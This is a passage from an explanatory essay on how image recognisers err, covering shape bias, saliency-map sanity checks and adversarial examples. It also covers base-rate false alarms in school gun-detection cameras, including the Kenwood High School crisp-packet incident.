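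A network's shape bias rises when it gets better at recognising shape, but also when it gets worse at recognising texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested shape recognition without penalising networks that also use texture. The researchers used the technique behind the generated duck-rabbits to make pictures from 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it labels both arrangements correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed 1 time in 81, or about 1.2%.

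Training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The networks may have learned to ignore texture, or to use local contours instead, without getting better at recognising how parts fit together. Differences between other models were much larger. A standard vision transformer scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, even though their accuracy on ImageNet was about 76% and 75%.

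### What vision-language models choose

CLIP, which also learned from images with captions, came closest to people in the tests by Burgert and colleagues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise found that using language during training shifted image encoders from texture towards shape on small cue-conflict images. But models can also learn how parts fit together without text. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, scored 61% on the rearranged pictures.

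Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original cue-conflict images to vision-language models that answer in words. The models either chose from the 16 categories or wrote a short description, which the researchers matched to a category. Models that could do both chose the shape about 62% of the time in the multiple-choice test and 64% when writing descriptions. In the multiple-choice test, individual models ranged from 48% for GPT-4V to 74% for a version of InstructBLIP. Newer models may behave differently.

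The image encoder was only one influence on whether a model chose shape or texture. The complete models chose the shape anywhere from 9.5 percentage points less often to 7.4 points more often than their encoders did. The models whose probabilities the researchers could read usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's two most probable answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. A high confidence score for "cat" therefore didn't mean that the picture contained no evidence for "elephant". LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers about the duck-rabbit were similarly one-sided.

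Other features can conflict too. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used pictures of colour words printed in a different colour, such as the word "blue" in red. The models tended to follow the written word. This test sets reading against colour, so it doesn't show whether the same models prefer shape to texture.

### Changing the choice with a prompt

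Gavrikov and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices by asking for the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the picture. Asking about texture usually had the larger effect. The researchers then had another language model write new prompts, test them and revise them based on the results. With these prompts, InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose the shape between 49% and 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the neutral question. Its overall accuracy, which counted either the shape or the texture as correct, changed little. This search for prompts used the same images as the final measurement, so the prompts might work less well on new images.

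Editing the picture had a much larger effect. Shuffling pieces of the image reduced this model's share of shape answers to 6%, and adding random noise raised it to 92%. Both edits made the models less accurate, because each damaged one of the features the models could have named.

People also have trouble following such instructions. Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, but the participants still chose the shape about 70% of the time. They had little time to look, so some may have recognised the shape before they could find the texture.

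The effect of a prompt is weak evidence about which feature a model normally relies on. "Elephant" is a good answer to a prompt that asks for the texture, but that is a different question from "Which option best describes the image?" A changed answer shows that the model can identify the texture when asked. It is a further problem for the second premise of the original argument, because the same model, with the same weights and pictures, can appear to rely mainly on shape or equally on shape and texture, depending on the question.

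### A ball or a bald head seen from far away

None of these experiments used a small, bright object with almost no visible surface detail, like the linesman's head at Inverness. In long-shot footage, a ball 8 to 20 pixels across and a distant bald head both look like smooth, pale patches.

A detector that relies on texture should confuse the ball with the linesman's bald head because their surfaces look alike. One that relies on local shape should also confuse them, because both have a short, curved edge between light and dark. A detector that used global shape could do better by taking in the linesman's neck and shoulders. The ball's own shape would not help in this way, because local and global shape hardly differ for an object so small. A single filter in DeepBall's first layer can cover almost an entire ball on the far side of the pitch.

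The camera's error therefore doesn't favour either side of the dispute. Edited footage could separate the two explanations by changing either the surface of the head or its outline:

| Change to the head in the picture | If the detector relies on texture | If it relies on local shape |
|---|---|---|
| Add fine stripes but keep the outline | Fewer false positives | Little change |
| Make the outline square but keep the smooth, pale surface | Little change | Fewer false positives |

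The results for ImageNet classifiers may not predict which pattern would appear. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour, than networks trained on everyday photographs. A detector that picks out a ball against grass may depend heavily on brightness or colour, in which case neither change in the table would have much effect.

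The test would also need footage in which the head is large enough to edit. A square 8 pixels wide contains only about 14 more pixels than the circle that fits inside it, and blur in the video could hide the corners. At a width of 20 pixels the difference is about 86 pixels, so the linesman nearest the camera would be the better subject.

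## What a wrong label can and cannot show about the features behind it

Gizmodo explained the error at Inverness by writing that the linesman's head was "just bright enough, and just round enough" to pass for a football. Explanations like this rest on a common inference that if a model labels an object "ball" and the object shares a feature with balls, such as a round outline, the model must rely on that feature to recognise balls.

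The linesman's head shared several features with a ball. It was round, bright, pale and small in the picture, and it appeared to be inside the pitch. A detector that scored objects only on roundness might choose the sunlit head, and so might one that used only brightness or only colour. The error alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations to the others.

The error does at least suggest that the system followed the linesman's head partly because it looked like a ball. Otherwise it would be a strange coincidence that the camera kept settling on one of the most ball-like objects in view. Even this calls for some caution, since a video of a camera drifting towards an empty stand would probably not have become famous. The error also shows that the neck and shoulders, which distinguish a head from a ball, didn't count for enough to make the system reject the head.

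An error can also depend on the object the model should have chosen. If the yellow ball scored lower than a white one would have, the ball's colour could have made the difference, even though the head would have been just as round and bright with either ball.

### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment would support a stronger argument. If darkening only the linesman's head in the footage removes the false positive, then brightness affected the detector's output in those frames. Repeating the test on many frames would show how general the effect is.

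Cutting out the head leaves a hole unlike anything in ordinary footage, and the score may fall because of the hole rather than because the head is missing. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) discusses this problem and suggests replacing the region with the same region from a matching real image. For the linesman, that could be a frame in which he stands in the same place wearing a hat. The replacement must not introduce new clues. The study examined detectors of AI-generated pictures, so it couldn't use an image generator to fill the regions, because that would have added the traces those detectors detect.

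Features can also act jointly. The table gives made-up ball scores from two detectors for four versions of the head. Each detector reports a ball if its score is above 0.30.

| Version of the head | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Round and bright | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Round and dark | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Square and bright | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Square and dark | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Detector A needs both features, so either edit removes the false positive. Someone who tried only the darker head might conclude that brightness alone caused the error. Detector B needs just one of the two, so neither edit has any effect by itself, and someone who tried them separately might conclude that neither feature matters. Only the fourth version, which changes both, shows that Detector B uses them.

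Finally, a result from one model may not hold for another. The LLaVA models switched between duck and rabbit at different angles from one another, even though they shared an image encoder. Pixellot's current software may likewise use different features from the version used at Inverness.

### Heat maps of important pixels

Researchers often make a heat map, or saliency map, instead of editing a picture. It colours each pixel by its supposed importance to the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, meaning how much the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. If a linear classifier gives a two-pixel image the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is the two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value or combine many gradients.

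A heat map with the linesman's head in bright red may not explain the error, because it might look much the same for a network that had learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so it could only guess when given new images. If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

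When the network's weights were random, plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed the test because their maps stayed almost the same. Those maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network.

Some methods gave mixed results. In maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, a bird remained recognisable after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the signs of the values had become unrelated to the original ones. The multiplication helps to explain why the bird remained recognisable. A black pixel has the value 0, so its importance is 0 whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background will show up even if the weights are random.

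*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images. When each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted that object and passed a modified version of the test. The paper still accepts that a map can't explain a model it doesn't depend on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to detectors, which are closer to a ball-tracking camera than classifiers are.

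Even if a heat map passed these tests, that would not be enough to show that it had found a shortcut. In a well-known case from 2019, a heat map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one of the two categories. The researchers concluded that the classifier relied on the watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the map would have highlighted it anyway.

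Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half the dogs and half the cats had one, so it was useless. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version to allow for chance differences between networks.

Networks used the watermark when it helped distinguish dogs from cats in their training photographs. Given a random dog and a random cat, these networks ranked them correctly 92% of the time on test photographs with the same pattern, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both animals. Heat maps did not reveal this difference, because all five methods tested gave the watermarked area extra importance whenever a watermark was present, even for networks that had never seen one in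 training. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in the area's importance, while its connection to the label explained at most 3%.

This is strong evidence against using these five methods to find shortcuts, though GradCAM was not among them. Clark and colleagues found that watermarks got much less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels, an encoding choice unrelated to the picture's content. The linesman's sunlit head is a bright area with a sharp edge, so it could stand out in such an importance map whether or not brightness had caused the error.

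There is a mathematical limit as well. Two popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, compare the picture with a baseline, such as a black image, and divide the difference between the two scores among the features:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - f(\text{baseline})$$

Suppose that only brightness varies, and that a detector gives a black patch a ball score of 0 and the linesman's head, with a brightness of 0.8, a score of 0.55. The feature importance Φ of brightness must then be 0.55. But the score might rise steadily until brightness reaches 0.8, or it might peak at 0.70 when brightness is 0.6 and then fall to 0.55. Darkening the head slightly would lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second, although Φ is the same in both.

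Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, methods of this type can do no better than random guessing at predicting how changing a feature would affect the output. The theorem is about what the methods can guarantee without further assumptions, so it doesn't imply that every map is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model many times with different inputs can work better.

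*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared heat maps for chest X-rays with regions marked by radiologists, and with control regions in the wrong place or of the wrong size. It also covered each cell of a 16-by-16 grid in turn to test whether the highlighted cells affected the model's answer. The maps for specialised X-ray classifiers passed every check, but those for each of the vision-language models failed at least one. A heat map can suggest which regions affected an answer, but an experiment on the same model has to confirm it.

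### Looking inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can change its internal values as well as its input. They can delete information, as Takatsuki and colleagues did with the duck and rabbit patches in LLaVA, or copy it from one run into another. Copying is similar to using a matching real image, because the network receives values it has computed instead of unfamiliar zeros.

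The methods differ in what they can establish and in the access they require:

| Method | What it can establish | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep over many values of one variable | Where the output changes, and how sharply | Permission to submit images |
| Pair of images that differ in one feature | Whether that change affects the output | Permission to submit images |
| Heat map based on gradients | Which regions are worth testing | The model's weights |
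| Intervention inside the network | Which internal values the output depends on | The model's weights |

Interventions inside the network can be hard to interpret because an internal value may not correspond to a feature people can name. Finding that the output depends on a particular patch of the picture doesn't show whether the patch's outline, brightness or colour mattered.

### Tests for the duck-rabbit and the camera

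Woolf changed only the drawing's rotation, so the series supports a stronger conclusion than Gizmodo's remark. The label depended on the drawing's orientation, but the series could not show which feature was responsible, because rotation turns every feature at once, including the bill or ears, the eye and the small notch that forms the rabbit's mouth.

Woolf suggested that training photographs might show ducks and rabbits in typical orientations. If the label depends on the direction of the long shape, a mirror image should get the same label as the original, because the shape still lies on its side. Redrawing only the ears so that they point upwards should make the label "rabbit" more likely. Removing the notch at each angle would test a competing explanation. Someone with access to the service could run these tests without seeing its weights, but the results might not apply to the version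 Woolf used in 2019.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Takatsuki and colleagues swapped the language model's queries between runs with different versions of the drawing and found that this had a negligible effect. Rotation therefore doesn't seem to work by making the model look for different information in the picture. This fits their other evidence that rotation changes the information in the patches themselves, but Google's service may work quite differently.

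The camera needs more tests because more features are in question. Each of these edits changes one feature of the linesman's head and leaves the others as they were:

| Feature | Edit | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Roundness | Make the outline square | Area, brightness and colour |
| Brightness | Darken the head | Outline and hue |
| Colour | Change the hue | Outline and brightness |
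| Position | Move the linesman away from the pitch | His size and lighting in the picture |

Since the features may act jointly, the best design would include every combination. Four features with two settings each give 16 versions of a frame. Eight pairs of versions differ only in brightness, so averaging the differences within those pairs gives the overall effect of brightness. Comparing the differences from pair to pair shows whether that effect depends on the other features. Also recolouring the match ball white would double the number of versions to 32 and test whether the yellow ball contributed.

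The linesman's position could affect the neural network's score or a later rule that excludes objects outside the pitch, so the test would have to record the score before the software applied any such rule. In the earlier projection example, a linesman 1 metre outside the touchline had a head that appeared 2.3 metres inside it. If he moved another 5 metres away from the pitch, towards the camera, his head would appear about 3.8 metres outside. If the camera then stopped following his head but its ball score stayed the same, the rule would be responsible.

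Ordinary footage could help check the edits. When a cloud covers the sun, the head darkens but keeps its shape, and the picture remains natural. But the ball and the grass darken too, so such footage can't replace the edited versions.

### A turtle labelled "rifle"

The linesman's head and the ball look alike, which makes the error understandable. Researchers have deliberately produced other errors without such a resemblance, using altered inputs called adversarial examples. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface, photographed 100 times from various viewpoints. Google's Inception-v3 classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in two. It labelled an unaltered print of the same turtle correctly every time.

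The researchers chose the label "rifle" for the turtle at random, and they also made a baseball that the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs. These labels therefore do not show that a turtle shares a feature with a rifle, such as its outline, or a baseball with an espresso, at least not a feature that people can see.

Such results show that a classifier has a weakness, but not how often it will fail in normal use. Nobody intended the linesman's head or the duck-rabbit to mislead software. Accidental errors like these are better evidence of what can go wrong with the pictures a system ordinarily receives. *Why Google’s Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle* (Vanian, 2017) reported Athalye's concern that criminals might exploit constructed errors, for example to fool security cameras, though Athalye acknowledged that this was speculation.

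Why would an altered surface make a turtle a "rifle"? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers use patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't notice. Let *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *f* measure the strength of a pattern in the image *x*. The pattern is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \geq \rho$$

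for some positive number *ρ*, where 𝔼 means the average over all images. Suppose a faint pattern has an average strength of +0.1 in dogs and −0.1 in cats. It is useful by this definition, but a change of 0.2, perhaps too small for anyone to see, could reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern that loses its usefulness in this way "non-robust". Ordinary training strengthens such patterns too, because they lower the loss.

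To test this explanation, the researchers made changes to CIFAR-10 photographs that were almost invisible to people but caused a classifier to mislabel them. They then trained a new classifier on the changed photographs with the wrong labels, so a picture of a dog might be labelled as a cat. If the changes were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. But it labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

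Some visible features might have matched the wrong labels slightly and helped the classifier. A second version of the test addressed this objection by changing every label according to a fixed rule, for example by labelling all dogs as cats. A classifier that learned from the visible animals would then get ordinary photographs wrong. Accuracy on them was still 43.7%, so the unnoticed patterns must have carried real information about the labels.

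This doesn't explain every constructed error. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, demonstrated some that come from flaws in the classifier rather than from predictive patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause. Networks store more features than they have separate dimensions for, so the features interfere with each other. This account may be compatible with the one based on predictive patterns. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training a network to resist constructed errors makes it stop using non-robust features, so it stores fewer features and they interfere less. The study still describes the origin of these errors as an open question.

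Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object to calling the unnoticed patterns real features. They made pictures that contained mainly these patterns and trained networks on them in several ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it achieved with the original pictures, while one trained without labels to match altered copies of the same picture reached only 7.4%. With pictures made from features that resist small changes, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that the unnoticed patterns are more like shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

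That is a good reason to doubt that the patterns capture much about what dogs or turtles are. But a given classifier may still rely on them, because a shortcut can determine its label too. So when an error is accidental, a list of visible similarities may leave out the feature that mattered. For the linesman's head, the list would be "round, bright, pale and inside the pitch", and tests of all four could come out negative. There is no evidence that unnoticed patterns caused the error at Inverness, but no one outside Pixellot can rule them out.

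### Would a person have made the same mistake?

The Verge wrote that "a human being would never make this mistake" and attributed the camera's error to a limited understanding of footballs and human anatomy. This combines a claim about what people and machines do with a claim about what they know. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that these two kinds of claim need separate evidence.

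Performance is what a person, animal or machine does in a particular test, and competence is the underlying knowledge or ability. A baby who drops a toy may seem not to know that things fall, but may just have poor control of its hands. Babies look longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised, suggesting that they do know. A fair comparison of competence has to allow for limits like poor hand control. Sometimes a difference remains even then. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because it could not produce speech sounds, and it still failed to learn the grammar.

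Image classifiers and people also work under different limits. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "this looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". In an experiment Firestone describes, people saw meaningless-looking patterns that a classifier had labelled with high confidence as familiar objects. When people had to choose from a few of the classifier's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict. Some altered pictures mislead classifiers through changes too small to appear on an ordinary screen, so people who aren't misled may not have received the same information. When researchers added a simulated human retina to classifiers, some pictures that misled the classifiers also misled people who saw the pictures briefly.

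*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that the features described by Ilyas and colleagues may likewise be hard for people to recognise because human vision is less acute or can't handle patterns spread across a whole image. But agreement above chance still leaves room for many differences. Firestone also gives an example of a difference that better test conditions don't remove. Nine convolutional networks did little or no better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same, although people found the task easy and had the same two answers to choose from.

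Similar accuracy is not enough to show that people and models make the same mistakes. If each gets 90% of the pictures right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. A common measure of agreement allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a-e}{1-e}$$

Here *a* is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance. *κ* is only about 0.17 if they match on 85% of pictures, but 0.89 if they match on 98%. It doesn't depend on which wrong label each gave, though that matters too. In the experiment with unusual poses, hurried people and classifiers had similar scores but confused objects with different things.

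The Verge's claim is very plausible for someone watching the match. A person sees the linesman's body and follows the play, so they would be unlikely to keep mistaking his head for the ball. But a detector that works on single frames has no information about movement, and one like DeepBall has only the labels "ball" and "background". To compare people with such a detector fairly, researchers could show them small patches from the Inverness footage, some with balls and some with heads, for a fraction of a second each, and require them to answer "ball" or "not a ball".

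If people given the same information as the detector confused the same heads with balls, the missing surroundings and movement would explain much of the difference between people and the detector at the match. If they recognised nearly all the heads, The Verge's explanation would be more convincing. The detector could still have failed for lack of suitable training examples, and a detector trained only to separate balls from background never had to learn what a head is.

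## Alarms from cameras that act on what they recognise

When a football camera follows a bald head instead of the ball, viewers miss part of the match. Other camera systems call the police, fine a driver or slow a car when they recognise something, so a single false positive can harm an innocent person. Some of these systems look for things so rare that most of their alarms will be false even if the detector is hardly ever wrong.

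### Why most alarms for rare things are false

The false positive rate is the share of cases *without* the object in which the system reports it anyway. Precision, used earlier for a football detector, is the share of reports that are correct. If TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and TN is the number of cases in which the system correctly reports nothing, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

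The two can differ greatly because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases in which the object is present.

Suppose a school district's cameras produce a million views a day, and one view a year shows a real weapon. The detector never misses a weapon and raises one false alarm per 100,000 views. That makes 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 in a year with one true alarm. The detector classifies 99.999% of views correctly, but less than 0.03% of its alarms are correct.

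Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same answer. An alarm is 100,000 times more likely when there is a weapon than when there isn't, which is very strong evidence. But the odds of a weapon in any given view are about 1 to 365 million before the alarm, so they are still only about 1 to 3,650 after it.

A detector with a much higher false positive rate can still have far better precision if it looks for something more common. Suppose 1 driver in 100 is holding a phone, and a roadside camera flags all of them but also 1 in 1,000 of the others. Out of 100,000 drivers, it flags 1,000 correctly and 99 wrongly, so its precision is 91%, even though its false positive rate is 100 times the weapon detector's.

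A detector's confidence score doesn't normally correct for label shift, the difference between how common weapons are in the training images and how common they are where the camera is used. If half the training images showed weapons, a score of 0.9 can mean only a tiny chance that there is a weapon in a school corridor, where weapons are far rarer.

### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The Baltimore Banner reported that he had been eating crisps. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches footage from existing security cameras for guns.

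The software flagged Allen shortly before 7:04 p.m. with 90% confidence, according to a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises the complaint, and no court has yet ruled on its allegations. Omnilert's own monitoring team looked at an image, approved the alert and forwarded it to school staff and police.

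The table follows the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time, which comes from the complaint.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert arrives for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
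| 7:21 p.m. | The police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The reviewers therefore made the right decision 17 minutes before the police arrived. But 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The school system says that only its safety department decides whether to call the police and that everyone else gets the notices "for awareness purposes".

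The principal was one of these other recipients. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the incident, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings. The principal opened the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the text message announcing the cancellation, and the principal reported noticing it only after speaking to the police. But the students' lawyer says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, which implies that the principal knew about it.

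At least six police cars came. According to the complaint, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the officers then gathered round the picture from the alert, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. The lawsuit alleges that they had the picture before they arrived but didn't look at it properly.

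Omnilert and the school superintendent both said the system had worked as intended, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The claim is reasonable if "the system" means software that reports possible guns and safety staff who check them. The claim is much less convincing if the system includes the messages, which gave a dozen other people a picture of a supposed gunman and the chance to act on it. Suppose there are 12 cancelled alerts a day, each sent to 15 people, and each recipient overlooks one cancellation in 100,000 and calls the police. Armed officers would respond to a cancelled alert about twice every three years.

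### The hand, the packet and the question of bias

Omnilert said the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. Allen disagreed when the police showed him the picture. The inspector general's report instead attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held an item extending slightly beyond his fingers.

Both explanations are hypotheses, since neither comes with a test that varied the packet and the gesture separately.

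Allen is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none because, according to The Baltimore Banner, the software considers only a moving object, not a person's race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, since a detector that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with one group, for example if a dark object is harder to distinguish from a dark hand in poor light. Investigators would need to compare false alarm rates between groups, allowing for how often each group appears on camera. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no test of the software can answer.

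### What the published error figures measure

Staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since the district bought the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. An alert that required no call was not necessarily wrong, because the camera may have correctly detected a police officer's gun. Precision could therefore be somewhat higher than 1%, although several news reports, including WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, say that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. On the other hand, if Omnilert's staff approved every alert before forwarding it, as they did at Kenwood, these figures cover only alerts that had already passed one round of human review.

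The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day in the county. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so this would mean about one false alarm per camera every two years. In a press release for its third-generation software, Omnilert mentions processing video at 15 frames per second. If all the cameras ran at that speed day and night, they would produce about 12 billion frames a day, and 12 false alarms would be one per billion frames. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rate while a school district received more than 4,000 false alarms a year.

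None of these figures shows how many real guns the system would miss. WYPR (2024) reported that when a school board member asked that year what the cameras had found, the superintendent replied that they were mainly a deterrent, whose effect might be impossible to quantify, and offered a report on false alarms such as water guns. Omnilert's competitor ZeroEyes (2026) says it has verified thousands of accurate firearm detections, but calculating precision would also require the number of false alarms, and calculating recall would require the number of missed guns.

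Real guns are too rare in schools for a district to measure a system's recall from everyday use. The district could instead inform the police and have testers carry replicas past its cameras outside school hours. If the system detected 90 out of 100, its recall under those conditions would probably be within about 6 percentage points of 90%.

### A clarinet, a scratched head and the moon

In December 2025 an alert from ZeroEyes led to a lockdown at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, where a student was carrying a clarinet. The company said the student had held it like a rifle. The obvious similarities to a rifle are the clarinet's long, dark tube and the way the student held it, but no published test has separated their effects. ZeroEyes employs military and police veterans to check each image before sending an alert, so human reviewers had approved this one too.

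Baltimore County had another false alarm in November 2025, at Parkville High School. CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students so that the police could search the building, but doesn't identify what the software had mistaken for a gun.

Road cameras have made similar mistakes. In 2023 a Dutch driver was fined €380 for using a phone at the wheel, but said he had only been scratching his head. Both actions involve raising a hand beside the ear, which may have caused the error. An official had checked the photograph before the fine went out. In 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of the car's display showing a low moon as an amber traffic light, and said that the car kept trying to slow down. The moon was round, yellow and at about the height of a traffic light, but the video can't show which of these features mattered.

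Missing a real gun can be much worse than raising a false alarm. In January 2025 Omnilert's system did not detect the gun that a student carried into Antioch High School in Nashville before a fatal shooting. Omnilert told CBS News that the gun was not visible to the camera, so no camera-based system could have detected it. A survivor sued the company in 2026. Landymore quotes the question "Why is this any better than a metal detector?" in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. A metal detector can find a gun under clothing, but only at the entrance where it stands. Cameras cover more of a school but can detect a gun only when it is visible.

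### How sure a system should be before it acts

After the students sued, Omnilert apologised for what they had gone through and defended sending any image that could show a firearm for review, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This is a good argument for checking doubtful images, but a much weaker one for sending armed police.

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *M* the harm from not acting on a real weapon, and *C* the harm from acting when there is none. Acting does less harm on average if

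$$pM > (1-p)C$$

In the example, the odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 3,650, so *M* must be more than 3,650 times as large as *C*. A quick look at a picture easily meets this condition. If each look takes ten seconds, checking all the false alarms takes about ten hours a year. Sending armed officers to confront a teenager may not meet it, because the encounter could itself be fatal. The Public Justice Center (2025), a critic of the school system's surveillance, said the encounter at Kenwood could have been.

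If reviewers approve every alarm for a real weapon and wrongly approve one false alarm in 100, about 37 false alarms a year remain for each real weapon. Sending police is then justified if *M* is more than about 37 times *C*, which many more people would accept. The students want the court to stop the district from using Omnilert only until it improves its training and procedures. The Public Justice Center goes further and wants the district to spend less on surveillance and more on measures such as restorative practices.

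### Four safeguards and what each can miss

Each of the usual safeguards leaves some false alarms in place and can also cause the system to miss a real weapon.

| Safeguard | False alarms that remain | Real weapons it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Errors with high confidence scores | Weapons that are small, blurred or partly covered |
| Agreement across frames | Errors that last for many frames | Weapons visible only briefly |
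| "Not sure" answer | Errors with high confidence scores | Uncertain cases that nobody checks in time |
| Human review | Images that also mislead the reviewer | Weapons that the reviewer dismisses |

A threshold of 0.95 would have stopped the Kenwood alert, if the complaint is right about the 90% confidence, but also every alert about a real gun that scored 0.90. A higher threshold can't easily make up for a very low base rate. If it cut the false alarms in the example by nine tenths and the detector still missed no weapons, there would be 365 false alarms for each real weapon. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could make only one false report in 365 million views.

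Requiring several frames to agree works well against brief flickers, but less well against errors that persist, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and tend to produce the same error. Suppose each frame has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false detection, and a false detection has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame. The chance of three in a row is then 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1 in 1,200, hardly better than using one frame. If the errors were independent, it would be one in a billion. The moon stays in view for minutes, so waiting for more frames would not have helped the Tesla, though a map of where the traffic lights are might have.

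A "not sure" answer is useful only if there is something sensible to do next. The authorities can decline to fine a driver when a photograph is unclear, though this lets some phone users go. A school has no equally harmless default, so it has to pass uncertain images to a person quickly. Omnilert's policy of sending for review anything that could be a firearm has much the same effect.

Omnilert's human monitors wrongly approved the Kenwood alert within seconds, while the district's reviewers took a minute or two and correctly cancelled it. The company advertises verification in as little as three seconds. That speed matters in a shooting but leaves little time to study a hand and a crisp packet. One case isn't enough to establish that speed caused the monitors' error.

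The base rate problem also affects reviewers. If more than 99% of alerts need no police response, a reviewer who cancels every alert without looking will be right more than 99% of the time. The district could detect such a reviewer by mixing staged images of guns into the reviewers' work, as long as it kept the images out of the live alarm system.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year, and have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format. Investigators could not confirm the earlier training because the district had no attendance records. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported the finding that the school system loses control of an alert once the police become involved. Under a stricter arrangement, only the reviewers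 would see an alert until they approved it. The principal at Kenwood would then have had no picture to forward, but if the reviewers dismissed a real gun, nobody else would have seen the alert and could correct them.
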